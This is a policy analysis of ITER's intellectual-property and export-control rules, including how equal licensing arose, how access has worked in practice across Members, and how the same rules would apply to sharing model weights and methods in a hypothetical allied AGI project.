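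This limits what an irrevocable licence is worth. Suppose Korea licenses an invention to the United States and later bans exports of that kind of technology. The licence remains valid, and American laboratories can keep using any documents they already have, but Korea no longer has to send drawings, parts or advice. If the invention is in a published patent, the Americans may manage without them. But a licence to the secret coating process would be nearly worthless to Korea if the United States banned the export of the recipe before Korea received it.

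The exception also depends on each Member's own laws. A government can widen it by changing its own rules, because paragraph 5 is not limited to the laws that existed in 2006 or to items on internationally agreed lists. International standards would not constrain the government much. Sauter points out that the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate nuclear export controls, are not binding. For goods with both civilian and military uses, each government decides what level of risk is unacceptable.

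In the United States, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) told suppliers that published designs are free of export controls, but that design refinements and "production know-how" can need a licence. The coating recipe would count as production know-how. The guidance also warned that some of the partners' technical representatives had ties to institutions "of concern", which brought extra requirements.

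The United States still allowed some sharing of technology. Its national laboratories had obtained export licences to send technology to the ITER Organization and its partners. In 2007 the Commerce Department reviewed the system that will recover unspent fuel from ITER's exhaust, and classified both the equipment and the technology as EAR99, the category for items not on its control list.

The Members have also tried to prevent delays. ITER's *Anything to declare?* describes a working group of about twenty officials, including export control authorities from every Member, set up partly to stop customs officers from blocking parts on their way to France. By December 2013, the ITER Organization had issued 20 end-user certificates, which assure an exporting government about who will use an item and for what purpose.

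Operating ITER may produce new technologies that need control. The Council can propose them for international control lists, but only by unanimous vote. If one Member objects, the others can still restrict exports under their own laws, and under paragraph 5 they would then not have to share those technologies.

### Disputes and outsiders

If Korea believed that the United States had not made its best efforts over the coating, it would have to use the same Article 25 procedure as in a dispute over royalties. Mediation is quick, since the meeting must begin within 30 days of a request and finish within another 60. The chair of the Council mediates, unless the chair comes from one of the two sides, in which case a Council representative from an uninvolved Member does. But neither side has to follow the mediator's recommendation, and the United States could decline to go to arbitration.

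Only the Members and the ITER Organization can use this procedure, so the Korean laboratory would have to persuade its government that a coating was worth a diplomatic dispute. Korea would then have to show that the United States had not tried hard enough, which is much harder to prove than the breach of a firm promise. The US government could enforce its contract with the company, but might not want to do so to help a foreign competitor.

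Weak enforcement may matter less in ITER than elsewhere. The Members will need one another's spare parts and expertise for decades, so a government that refuses a reasonable request can expect to be refused later. That prospect would do little to deter a Member that was about to leave or no longer needed the others.

Countries outside the project have no right to any licence. The Council unanimously sets the rules for licensing technology to companies in those countries. The ITER Organization must follow these rules for every such licence it grants (Article 5.3), but Members must follow them only when licensing Generated IP (Article 4.3). The American company could therefore sell its old coating process to a British firm without involving the Council, if US export law allowed it, but would have to follow the Council's rules to license an invention it had made for ITER.

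Being outside ITER has already affected Britain. When ITER invited private fusion companies to France to discuss sharing more of its know-how, Science|Business reported that companies based wholly in the UK would not receive all of it. A country can't join just by offering to pay, because the ITER Council must also agree unanimously, and it sets the conditions.

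## Why did Europe accept equal access for members that pay far less?

Europe inherited the equal-access rule from ITER's design phase, when four parties paid equal shares. The shares became unequal because Europe wanted the reactor in France. In return for paying half, it got the site, the most contracts and the most votes, but no better licences than anyone else. The terms of that bargain don't cover technology rights, so Europe's reasons must partly be inferred. The most likely explanation is that Europe lost little by sharing the knowledge and needed parts from every other Member.

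### Four equal partners

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to cooperate on fusion at their Geneva summit in 1985, and the European Community and Japan soon joined them. Shannon (1995) wrote in *Organization of the ITER Project* that the four had fusion programmes "of about equal size". Åberg (2021), in *The ways and means of ITER*, a history of the early negotiations, found that many of the people involved thought no party could afford the next big machine alone. But each party had a national programme that competed with ITER for money, and it could leave if it felt it wasn't benefiting. In 1989 the four set up a working group to plan the next phase. The group discussed intellectual property together with procurement, finance and the location of the work, and tried to balance the benefits across these issues.

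In July 1992, the four parties therefore signed a treaty on the Engineering Design Activities, a programme to produce a complete design for the reactor. The treaty's preamble reaffirms a "principle of equality" that covers the parties' status, contributions and benefits (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Agreement Among the European Atomic Energy Community, the Government of Japan*). The parties had to provide equal resources and roughly equal numbers of staff, and their national teams received roughly equal shares of the work. *Agreement Signed on International Cooperation to Design Experimental Fusion Reactor* (1992), an official announcement, gives the total cost as about $1.2 billion, split four ways.

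The parties took equality seriously enough to accept some inefficiency. Germany, Japan and the United States each offered a site for the central design team, and none would withdraw. A task force concluded that a single site would be best, but the negotiators chose all three and made Moscow the formal seat of the project's council.

The 1992 rules on inventions are close to today's. If a party's national team invented something in the course of its work, that party or its staff could own the invention in every country. The other parties got an irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence to use it for fusion research and development. The 2006 treaty keeps this licence but requires the research to be publicly sponsored and lets a Member pass the licence on only within its own territory. The negotiators added these limits after the shares became unequal, but applied them to every Member.

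Contributions had begun to diverge much earlier. The IAEA's *ITER Council Proceedings* (2001) show that by the end of 1999 Europe had been assigned 35 percent of the research and development work, Japan 34 percent, the United States 16 percent and Russia 15 percent, measured in the project's accounting units. (The American figure stops in July 1999, shortly before the United States left.) Design work was more even, with 29 percent for Europe and 21 percent for Russia. Russia was short of money after the Soviet collapse, and Åberg reports that the others worked around its shortfalls as best they could. The licence clauses did not tie a party's rights to the amount of work it did, so Russia was entitled to the same licences as Europe for less than half as much research and development.

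### Cadarache against Rokkasho

Talks on building the reactor began in November 2001. By spring 2003 the negotiators had agreed on the legal status of the new organisation, but according to the European Commission (2003) they had not yet settled the site or the division of costs.

A Canadian consortium offered to host ITER at Clarington, near Toronto, and Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. Europe had two candidate sites, Cadarache in France and Vandellòs in Spain. European ministers chose Cadarache in November 2003 and gave Spain the European Domestic Agency as compensation. The Canadians withdrew the next month. The six remaining parties then met in Reston, Virginia, but failed to choose between Cadarache and Rokkasho (ITER Organization, *28 June 2005*, 2015). China and Russia supported Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported Rokkasho.

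The deadlock lasted another 18 months. In autumn 2004, according to TerraDaily (2005), the EU signalled that it would go ahead without some of its partners if necessary. It also improved its offer. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Europe was proposing "favourable conditions for Japan", including a set of fusion projects to run alongside ITER.

The European Union and Japan's *Joint Paper* (2005), dated 5 May, sets out what "the Host" and "the non-Host" would give each other, without specifying which side would be which. On 6 May a Japanese official, Toichi Sakata, told reporters that there was no decision on the site and that Japan had never made proposals suggesting it would concede, according to CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting*. The Parties to the ITER Negotiations (2005) did not name Europe as the Host and Japan as the non-Host until 28 June,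 in Moscow.

Europe accepted these terms:

- It would pay half the construction cost, and the cost of preparing the site on top. Japan and each of the others would pay a tenth.
- It would buy components worth a tenth of the whole project from Japanese industry, out of its own contribution. Japan could therefore supply 20 percent of the components while paying for 10 percent.
- It would give Japan a tenth of all staff posts from its own allocation.
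- It would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General, and hold a significant number of Council meetings in Japan.
- It would put €339 million into fusion projects in Japan, with Japan paying the same amount.
- If the demonstration power plant that follows ITER is an international project, it would support Japan's bid to host it.
- It would accept a voting system in which the Host could not dominate.

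Europe soon kept its promise on the Director-General. In November 2005 the negotiators unanimously agreed on Kaname Ikeda, then Japan's ambassador to Croatia (US Department of Energy, *Fifth Preparatory Meeting*, 2005).

As host, Europe took on further costs. The treaty's Annex on Site Support, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires it to provide the land free of charge, along with water, power connections and cooling. Europe also has to adapt the roads from Marseille for very heavy loads and pay for an international school for staff members' children.

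Europe wanted the site for industrial and scientific reasons. Hosting would bring construction work and highly paid staff to Provence, and would let Europe "maintain its position at the forefront of fusion" (Times Higher Education, *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France*). Japan gave way because it "really wants to promote ITER", the project's international team leader, Yasuo Shimomura, said in Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). He thought more delay would damage the whole fusion programme. Some scientists in France and Japan worried that hosting would take money from other fields.

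The long uncertainty over the site may also help to explain the licence rule. Until June 2005, Europe might have ended up paying 10 percent for a reactor in Japan. It had considered that outcome, since Times Higher Education's *Commission paper on cost to Europe of ITER fusion research project* compares Europe's costs for a reactor in Europe, Canada or Japan. Europe and Japan were the two parties most likely to pay the large share, but because either could have become a small payer, both had good reason to want full access for small payers. Demanding licences in proportion to payment would have been risky for either of them, though there is no direct evidence that this influenced the IP Annex.

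The wording of the treaty suggests that the negotiators reconsidered the question after the site was settled. The Moscow declaration referred only to "equitable sharing of the resultant benefits", which would have let Europe argue that it deserved a larger share of the technology. By the time the negotiations ended in April 2006, the preamble provided for equal shares for fusion research and used "equitable" for everything else.

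### What Europe gets for paying more

Members' contributions do affect how votes, posts and contracts are divided, which come in fixed quantities. The percentages below are from the 2005 terms for six parties. The votes are from the rules the European Commission described in 2006, after India had joined.

| | Europe | Japan | Each other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 50% | 10% | 10% |
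| Supply of components | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Staff posts | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Council votes during construction | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Research licences to Generated IP | All | All | All |

Article 6(10) of the ITER Agreement requires votes to reflect contributions, but Europe has a smaller share of the votes than of the costs. During construction, a decision needs six votes, so the other six Members can outvote Europe if they all agree, while Europe needs the support of at least three of them to pass a decision. Once the reactor is running, Europe will have six of the 20 votes, and a decision will need 11 votes from at least four Members. But as host, Europe can veto decisions on safety, licensing and environmental protection.

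The rule on staff is looser. Under Article 7(11), the project appoints people on their qualifications, "taking into account" an adequate distribution of posts in relation to contributions. A Member can use this to argue for more posts, but it has no fixed quota.

The contracts are probably worth the most to Europe. The negotiators divided the components into about 90 packages and allotted them to the Members. Most of Europe's contribution goes to European firms, although up to a fifth went to Japanese suppliers under the site bargain. European companies own what they invent while doing this work, and their engineers acquire skills that no licence covers. So although all Members have equal licences, Europe learns more than the others because it builds more of the machine.

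The treaty also makes it almost impossible for a larger payer to use its votes to get better licences. The Council adopts the rules for managing intellectual property under Article 6(7)(q), which doesn't require unanimity. If the Members can't reach consensus, six votes are enough, so the smaller Members could adopt rules that Europe opposed. But those rules have to comply with Article 10, which requires equal treatment. To change the IP Annex itself, the Council would have to recommend the change unanimously and all seven parties would have to ratify it (Article 28). A Member that pays 9 percent has no reason to ratify an amendment that reduces its access.

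### Why the knowledge was cheap to share

Knowledge is the standard example of what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. If Korea starts using a European magnet design, Europe and India can still use it, and nobody has to develop it again. But a Korean company can win the contract to make the magnet only if a European one doesn't. Adding a seventh Member therefore divided the contracts further but didn't reduce what the first six could do with the designs.

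The partners in the International Space Station, by contrast, each get a share of the research facilities and crew time. Canada's share is 2.3 percent, excluding the Russian segment. The partners have to divide these resources because an astronaut who spends an hour on a Japanese experiment can't spend the same hour on a Canadian one. ITER will have a similar problem when it starts running, since members with equal licences will still have to decide whose experiment goes first.

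Sharing can still make knowledge less valuable to its owner. If Korean companies could use the European magnet design to sell power plants, European manufacturers would lose customers. The treaty partly addresses this by letting owners charge for commercial use. In 2005, though, commercial competition was still distant. Åberg argues that fusion had suited diplomacy since the 1950s because it was prestigious and governments knew that usable results were a long way off. Raymond Orbach, who ran the US Department of Energy's science office, told reporters in 2005 that fusion plants could come on line by 2050. A patent filed in 2010 would normally expire around 2030, so its owner would give up little by letting rivals use it free for research. Trade secrets can outlast patents, but the free research licence doesn't cover secrets that companies already had.

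A Member also could not build a power plant from ITER's results alone. It would first have to build a demonstration plant, and it would need to breed its own tritium from lithium, using a lining around the fuel called a breeding blanket. According to Åberg, the central team designed only a simpler shielding blanket during the design phase and left the breeding modules to the national teams. A government that wanted a power plant would therefore need a strong programme of its own, whatever licences it held.

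Europe also needed the other Members' parts. The European Commission told European governments in 2006 that the division of components created "a high degree of interdependency". The Members accepted engineering risks so that more than one of them could learn to make the same part. For example, Europe and Korea both make parts of the vacuum vessel, which is ITER's first safety barrier. Akko Maas, who is responsible for knowledge management at ITER, said in an interview that any safety expert would advise using a single manufacturer. If Europe had insisted on better licences, it would have been asking Korea to build part of the vessel in return for inferior rights to the result. Korea could have refused to join, or joined and been slow to share its own inventions.

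This dependence can continue after relations between members worsen. Russia makes crucial components for ITER, and Monocle reported that ITER never considered expelling Russia over the invasion of Ukraine and has no mechanism for doing so.

### The free-riding objection

One objection to equal access is that it rewards governments for paying as little as possible. Korea gets the same licences as Europe for a fifth of the contribution, so a Member might as well pay the minimum and let another Member host.

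The objection to equal access is stronger for the members that joined late. The United States left the design work in 1999, when Congress would not support an extension. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on without it and finished a cheaper design in 2001. The United States came back in February 2003, along with China, and Korea followed in June 2003 and India in December 2005. The treaty's preamble makes the completed design available to all seven parties, and the four that joined or rejoined late each pay the same share of construction as Russia, which had stayed throughout.

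The newcomers were, however, good value for Europe. The design already existed, so letting India use it cost nothing extra, and India's contribution cut Europe's share of the construction cost from a half to five elevenths. Before the parties signed the treaty, the European Fusion Development Agreement's *Ministers to initial ITER agreement in Brussels* (2006) put that cost at €4.7 billion, which meant a saving for Europe of about €210 million. The saving was not guaranteed, because the parties agreed that the Council could, by unanimous decision, call on them for up to another tenth of the original estimate if the project needed it.

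ITER's Members also cannot easily free-ride, because a Member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. Governments that stay outside have no right to the licences.

The more realistic danger is that a Member joins on full terms and then pays late or too little. For fiscal year 2011, the US government proposed cutting its ITER funding by 41 percent. The physicist James Van Dam said in Physics Today's *ITER collaboration defuses standoff* that the Department of Energy had described the cut as a message to Europe to put its house in order. The IP Annex doesn't make licences conditional on prompt payment, so a Member that falls behind keeps its access. The other Members can put pressure on it in the Council, but they can't finish the machine without the parts it supplies.

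Giving members access in proportion to what they paid would have saved Europe no money, because withholding licences from Korea would not have made the reactor any cheaper. Without the deal, Europe would have had to pay for more of the machine itself or build a smaller one. Compared with those options, paying 45 percent of the cost for access to all the results was attractive, even if others got the same access for 9 percent.

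Roberts, who took part in the negotiations for the US Department of Energy, doubted in *The ITER Agreement* (2007) that anyone would want to go through these compromises again, and expected future projects to reuse the agreement with only minor changes. Reusing it may be realistic for another large experiment, but members would give up much more by copying the licence rule in a project whose results they could sell, or use against one another, within a year or two.

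## Has access been equal in practice?

All seven Members have kept the same formal rights, even those that delivered late or came under sanctions. In practice, a Member's access has depended on whether companies declared their inventions, whether anyone could find the right document, and how many of the Member's own people worked at ITER. Most of the evidence comes from the ITER Organization, and it covers what the Members have made available much better than what anyone has done with it.

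### What the Members have declared

The ITER Organization's Intellectual Property Board monitors the database of declared inventions. In 2016, according to Takano, the Domestic Agencies' contact persons used their yearly meeting to review the state of the database, recent publications and a progress report from each Member.

The database filled slowly. According to the ITER Organization, it held 33 records in about 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect. By the end of 2023, the Members and the ITER Organization had submitted 368 declarations of Generated IP. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but that difference can't explain such a large increase.

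The ITER Organization's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) breaks down the 368 declarations by source. The table lists them alongside the number of contracts each Member had placed by the end of 2024, taken from the next year's report (ITER Organization, 2025). The declaration counts are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Source | Share of declarations | Declarations | Contracts placed |
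|---|---|---|---|
| ITER Organization | 38% | 140 | n/a |
| Europe | 23% | 85 | 725 |
| Russia | 12% | 44 | 800 |
| United States | 9% | 33 | Over 1,000 |
| India | 7% | 26 | 50 |
| China | 4% | 15 | Over 93 |
| Japan | 4% | 15 | Over 1,000 |
| Korea | 3% | 11 | Over 300 |

Every Member can draw on far more than it has put in. Korea made 3 percent of the declarations and can ask for licences to the other 97 percent. Europe, the largest payer, made less than a quarter, so it isn't giving away most of the technology in return for little. (It does pay for much of the work behind the ITER Organization's own inventions.)

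The differences between Members are harder to explain. India declared about 26 inventions from 50 contracts, while Japan declared about 15 from more than 1,000. Contracts vary widely in size, and Members may count them differently. But Japanese companies built nine of the huge D-shaped magnets that surround the plasma, and the steel cases for all nineteen, so it seems unlikely that they invented so much less than Indian companies did. They may have treated more of their methods as Background IP, or reported fewer of their inventions.

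Korea's low figure suggests that encouragement isn't enough. Its Domestic Agency has an intellectual property officer and trains staff and suppliers in the rules, and the institute that hosts it rewards inventors. If companies in some countries declare less than those in others, access is unequal, and the treaty can't easily correct this because no Member can request a licence to an invention it doesn't know about.

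Declaring an invention doesn't license it, so the count of 368 also doesn't show how many inventions another Member has licensed, or how many anyone has used.

### A million documents

Most of what a fusion engineer would want from ITER is in reports, drawings and test results that nobody would patent. In November 2023 the ITER Council asked the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies to start working with private fusion companies, as long as this didn't interfere with building the machine. More than thirty companies came to a workshop in France the following year.

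According to the ITER Organization's *ITER enters a shared-information era*, ITER aimed to pass on both its "know-how" and its "know-how-not", meaning what it had learned from things that went wrong. One example is the thermal shield, a set of cooled panels that protects the magnets from heat. Chlorides corroded its cooling pipes and caused leaks. Abreu and Pitts (2026), of ITER's science division, said in their talk *Status of ITER* that the fault would have made the finished tokamak inoperable. A company that had only the original design could repeat the mistake.

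Companies at the workshop said getting information was difficult. David Kingham of Tokamak Energy, a British firm, said personal relationships with ITER scientists had brought it some success but were no substitute for an official channel. Others worried about paying for tests that ITER had already done. They asked for a public list of research documents, a proper way to request them, and the chance to send employees to work beside ITER's staff.

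Part of the difficulty was legal, because many documents contain Background IP and someone has to check them before release. The files were also poorly organized. The ITER Organization estimated that more than a million documents needed better cataloguing. In 2023 its engineers were using more than ten software tools to manage engineering data, and some teams kept theirs in spreadsheets. The ITER Organization acknowledged that this made it hard for staff and the Domestic Agencies to find correct, approved diagrams, and planned to bring the data into one system over about three years. A Member with every legal right to a drawing could therefore have had trouble getting the current version.

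ITER's Private Sector Fusion Engagement project has since made some real changes:

- By May 2026 ITER had shared more than 10,000 documents, according to Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026), and was offering consultations and site visits.
- In December 2025 it released much of its software for simulating and analysing plasmas as open source, so anyone can download it.
- It has begun to admit private companies to the expert groups that coordinate research for ITER, which now cover engineering as well as physics.
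- Experienced staff are writing a Design Handbook to explain the main design decisions and the reasons for them. The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) gave the end of 2025 as the planned date for the first volume.

Ten thousand documents is about 1 percent of a million. Many of the rest are probably routine paperwork, so the proportion of useful material could be much higher, but nobody has published an estimate.

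A company still can't ask ITER directly for what it needs. A Member has to nominate it, and it normally goes through that Member's Domestic Agency with a specific technical need. The treaty gives rights to Members, not companies, so a start-up's access depends on how helpful its Domestic Agency is. Fusion for Energy has signed cooperation agreements with several start-ups, including Proxima and Gauss. Fusion Energy Insights advised companies, especially small ones, to continue their own development and not rely on ITER's help.

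Science|Business reported before the 2024 workshop that some in the private sector thought they had little to learn from ITER. That may be true for a company with a very different kind of reactor, but it is less convincing for tokamak builders, who share many of ITER's problems with magnets, welding and nuclear licensing.

### Who works at ITER

Kingham's reliance on personal relationships shows why it matters who works on the site. ITER staff know which of the million documents are worth reading, and they have skills that aren't written down in any document.

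The assembly of the tokamak suggests how much time those skills save. Abreu and Pitts reported that assembling a sector module took 18 months in 2021. After repairs to the parts, one module took seven and a half months and the next took six and a half. ITER had also reorganised its assembly contracts, so practice doesn't explain all of the improvement. But a laboratory that received the drawings and a licence would probably need much closer to 18 months than to six and a half for its first module.

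The table shows the ITER Organization's staff in March 2026, according to Abreu and Pitts. The figures match those for the end of 2025 in the organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026), except that the staff then included one more American. The last column adds project associates, who are not staff but come to ITER under agreements with their home institutes.

| Member | Share of construction cost | Staff, March 2026 | Share of staff | Project associates, end of 2025 |
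|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45% | 684 | 63% | 25 |
| Russia | 9% | 103 | 9% | 16 |
| China | 9% | 100 | 9% | 15 |
| Korea | 9% | 73 | 7% | 6 |
| Japan | 9% | 58 | 5% | 5 |
| United States | 9% | 41 | 4% | 0 |
| India | 9% | 19 | 2% | 152 |
| Other | n/a | 13 | 1% | 0 |

Europe has a larger share of the staff than of the costs, probably mainly because the jobs are in France. Europeans submitted about 63 percent of applications in 2025, almost exactly their share of the staff. ITER has been trying to recruit more widely, and 69 percent of those who joined that year came from the other six Members.

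Japan has fallen furthest short of what it negotiated. The 2005 bargain over the site would have given it about a fifth of the posts, but it has 5 percent. India has only 19 staff, but 171 people when associates are included, more than any Member except Europe. The United States has no associates, and its staff fell from 49 in 2020 to 41, while Russia's rose from 59 to 103. The two countries have identical licences, but Russia has more than twice as many people learning how the machine fits together.

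These people take their skills with them when they leave. Sixty staff left in 2025, and associates have a home institute to go back to. An engineer who spent years fitting magnets at ITER can teach colleagues at home to do it, or join a fusion company, without anyone needing a licence for what she learned. It is unclear how often this happens, because the turnover figures don't show where people went.

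More staff may leave soon. In August 2026 Renouveau & Démocratie (2026), which represents staff of the European Commission and Fusion for Energy, protested about a "significant number of redundancies" at the ITER Organization. Those who leave could take their skills to laboratories and companies sooner than planned, but ITER would lose those skills while it was finishing the tokamak.

### Late payments and sanctions

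The United States has tested whether a Member can fall behind on its contributions and keep its access. In December 2007, two months after the treaty took effect, Congress cut the $160 million planned for ITER that year. The final figure was about $37 million in 2023 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service. Funding fell again in 2017, from $147 million the year before to $62 million. The United States has also been in arrears on its cash contributions.

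There is no sign that the United States lost any access as a result. The Congressional Research Service's account of these years doesn't mention such a penalty, and the IP Annex doesn't provide for one. By the end of 2024 the United States had paid €581 million in cash, more than any Member except Europe. Since the Members' cash obligations may differ, that total doesn't show whether it had paid everything it owed, or paid on time.

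Deliveries of components are more uneven. ITER credits each Member for its parts in a special accounting unit. By the end of 2024 the United States had earned about 110,000 units, the fewest of any Member, while China had earned 190,000, though each owes one eleventh of the construction cost. The gap depends partly on when each Member's parts are due, so it doesn't show that the United States has defaulted. But if the Members had tied access to parts delivered so far, the United States would have had the least access.

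This test is weaker than it looks. For most of the period there was little to withhold, and the database had only 33 records around 2017. It would also have been self-defeating to stop sending technical information to a country that was using it to make parts for the machine.

Russia has been a harder test. The other Members continued to send it hardware after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, though they could have tried to keep it in the project while sharing as little as possible. A facility in Russia tests components for ITER's divertor, the part at the bottom of the chamber that removes exhaust and takes the most intense heat. A Japanese prototype passed its tests there in 2023, and a European supplier shipped one for testing in 2024. Russia's staff at ITER also grew by about a third between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

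This is good evidence that the Members have applied the rules equally under strain, at least where they need each other's facilities. It doesn't show that Russian companies have received every document they asked for, because export controls could block some documents without any public announcement.

### Britain and Switzerland

Britain and Switzerland took part through Europe, not as Members themselves. Both dropped out, and only Switzerland has come back. No Member has left since the treaty took effect, so the promise that a former Member keeps its licences remains untested.

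Britain's departure affected its companies more than the people already at ITER. British staff kept their jobs, and ITER moved them into the staff category "Other" with the Council's approval. At the end of 2022, according to the ITER Organization, that category had only one Swiss and one Ukrainian. The move brought it to 26 people a year later, but it shrank to 18 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, which suggests that ITER isn't replacing most of the Britons who leave. If so, Britain will gradually lose its contacts inside the project.

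British companies have no Domestic Agency to nominate them, although Tokamak Energy was able to attend the 2024 workshop and complain about access. The limits on what ITER shares apply to companies based wholly in the UK, so a British company with a subsidiary in a Member country may be able to apply through that country. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, also wanted easier access, so some of Tokamak Energy's trouble probably came from the state of ITER's files rather than from Brexit.

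The open-source release has reduced the disadvantage. A British engineer can now download the same simulation software as a French one. This is good for fusion, but it also means that a country no longer has to pay for ITER to get the software.

Switzerland was not a member of Fusion for Energy from 2021 to 2025. It became a full member again on 1 January 2026, after signing an agreement with the EU on research programmes. According to *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026), published by the Swiss government publication E2, Swiss companies can again bid for Fusion for Energy's contracts, Swiss citizens can work there, and Switzerland has a seat on its board. The article doesn't list access to inventions among the gains.

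One reason may be that Swiss scientists never entirely stopped working on ITER. In 2023, while Switzerland was out, the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne tested American prototypes of the lines that will carry heating power to the plasma. A laboratory with rare equipment can stay involved and learn from the work even while its country is out, unlike a manufacturer that can't bid for contracts.

### What the United States and China have gained

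US ITER (2026) lists manufacturing experience, new suppliers, trained workers and licensing experience among the benefits to American industry. The list is plausible, but it comes from the office that runs the American contribution and includes no measurements.

By the end of 2023, more than $900 million in ITER spending had gone to American companies and more than $500 million to national laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same report puts the total cost of the American contribution at $6.5 billion in 2023 prices. The companies were paid for difficult work and probably learned from it, but the contracts don't show that they learned more than they would have from building a machine at home.

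ITER took about 30 percent of the American fusion programme's budget from 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). A panel advising the Department of Energy nevertheless rated ITER "absolutely central" in 2024, partly because of what engineers had already learned from it about precision and quality control at industrial scale. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious in 2025, when it left Congress to consider how far, if at all, ITER gives American companies a strategic advantage.

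Equal licences are worth more to a country with more firms able to use them, and in 2024 the United States was home to 25 of the 45 or so private fusion companies in an industry survey. But most companies in a later survey expected a commercially viable plant by 2035, and ITER won't begin operating with deuterium and tritium until 2039. If the companies are even roughly right, they need ITER's construction lessons now, and its main experimental results will come too late for those first plants.

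China could gain in a similar way by using what it learns from ITER in its own fusion programme. There is good evidence that it has had the opportunity:

- Chinese manufacturers made 65 percent of the superconducting cable for ITER's large ring-shaped magnets, and one of the finished magnets under a contract paid for by Europe.
- A group led by the Southwestern Institute of Physics in Chengdu won the contract to assemble the divertor's components.
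- The same institute works on a Chinese tokamak called HL-3, and ITER signed an agreement to collaborate on it in December 2023.

An institute that assembles parts for ITER and also works on a tokamak at home can move people and methods between the two projects. But the agreement on HL-3 is a collaboration, so ITER should also learn from HL-3. None of this shows which ITER techniques China has used at home, or how much time they saved.

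It is harder still to show that China gained more than the others. Six Members made cable for the D-shaped magnets, and the American and Chinese shares were almost the same, at 7.8 and 7.5 percent. American industry also built the central solenoid, the stack of magnets in the middle of the machine, and this is among the hardest parts to make. China has declared few inventions, but so have Japan and Korea. If China gets more out of ITER, the most likely reason is that it spends more on using the knowledge, which the other Members were equally free to do.

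## What would an ally receive if ITER's rules were applied to an AGI project?

An ally would have a good claim to the weights of the model the project trained, and to any methods that researchers discovered and wrote down during the project. Its claim to the methods that American AI companies already had would be weak, though it would need those methods to train the next model. The United States could also use its export laws to withhold any of this.

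Suppose the United States and six allies, including Japan, sign a treaty that copies the IP Annex and replaces "fusion" with "AI". They share the cost as ITER's Members do, so the United States pays five elevenths and each ally pays one eleventh. The American Domestic Agency then hires an American AI company to train the model.

### How AI would fit ITER's categories

No court or government has applied the IP Annex to AI. The table is an interpretation of the treaty's definitions, and a company's lawyers could dispute several rows.

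| Asset | Likely category | What Japan could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained by the project | Generated IP | Free licence for publicly sponsored AI research, paid licence for commercial AI |
| Methods found during the project and written down | Generated IP | Same |
| The company's earlier models, if their weights are secret | Confidential Background IP | Best efforts towards a paid licence or a finished product, and only if the project needs them |
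| The company's existing training code and methods | Confidential Background IP | Same |
| The company's existing training data | Confidential Background IP, though outsiders own much of the content | Same |
| Data produced for the project | Generated IP or information | Free use in public research |
| Researchers' skill | None | Nothing |
| Computing time | None | Nothing |

New weights fit the definition of Generated IP fairly well. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, a secret must exist in documented form to count as intellectual property, and a file of weights meets that condition by itself. A company that guarded the file would probably meet the other conditions too.

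The drafters should still mention weights by name. If weights did not count as intellectual property, they would probably count as "information", which Members may distribute for non-commercial use. Any of the seven governments that had the weights could then put them on the internet.

The company's existing methods are a bigger problem for Japan, because AI companies keep them secret. Kaplan, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies rarely share even the record of how well their models predict text. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic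 said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Japan would be asking for the same kind of information to train its own models.

ITER's rule on old secrets would give Japan even less here than it gives Korea for the steel coating. Article 4.2.4 covers secrets that a contractor has "incorporated" into the items it delivers. Unlike a coated part, which contains its coating, a file of weights doesn't contain the code that trained it. The company could argue that it had used its methods without incorporating them, and so owed Japan nothing. If it lost that argument, it could still choose to supply "the same items" instead of a licence, perhaps by offering API access to the model while keeping the training code to itself.

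The project might also build on a model the company already had. The new weights would then derive partly from the old ones, and the company could object that handing them over would reveal most of its earlier model. The Annex defines "Improvements" to existing intellectual property but has no rule on who may use them. Training from scratch would avoid the dispute but take more time and money.

The company also can't license training data it doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that AI companies mostly take their training data from the internet and other public sources, generally without permission. Japan would be making a new copy of other people's books and articles, so it would need its own legal basis. American decisions that allow such copying would not settle the matter, because copyright law applies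 country by country.

Japan's best way to acquire researchers' skill would be to hire people. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of poaching staff to obtain secrets. The judge held that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Employees still can't take the documents with them, but a government that recruited a few experienced researchers could learn things from them that no treaty would require the company to teach.

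Japan could improve its position by doing some of the work itself. ITER's rule on joint ownership applies when nobody can separate the creators' contributions, and it would be hard to say which of a model's weights came from Japanese engineers and which from American ones. If a Japanese agency helped to train the model, Japan could claim to be a co-owner, which is much better than being a licensee. Paying a share of the bill would not be enough. Lending engineers to the project's central organisation would not be enough either, because that organisation owns what its staff create.

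### What the licence would allow

ITER's three levels of access suit a fusion magnet better than a general-purpose model. A Japanese university studying AI would qualify for the free licence, and a Japanese software company would have to pay. But Japan's health ministry might have no right to use the model to read scans, because that is neither AI research nor commerce. This gap hardly matters in ITER, where governments have few everyday uses for a tokamak, but use in public services might be an ally's main reason for paying into an AGI project.

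Article 20 would bar the United States and Japan alike from using the project's technology for military purposes. But it doesn't cover independently developed technology, so the US military could use American companies' own models, while an ally without such companies would have no equivalent.

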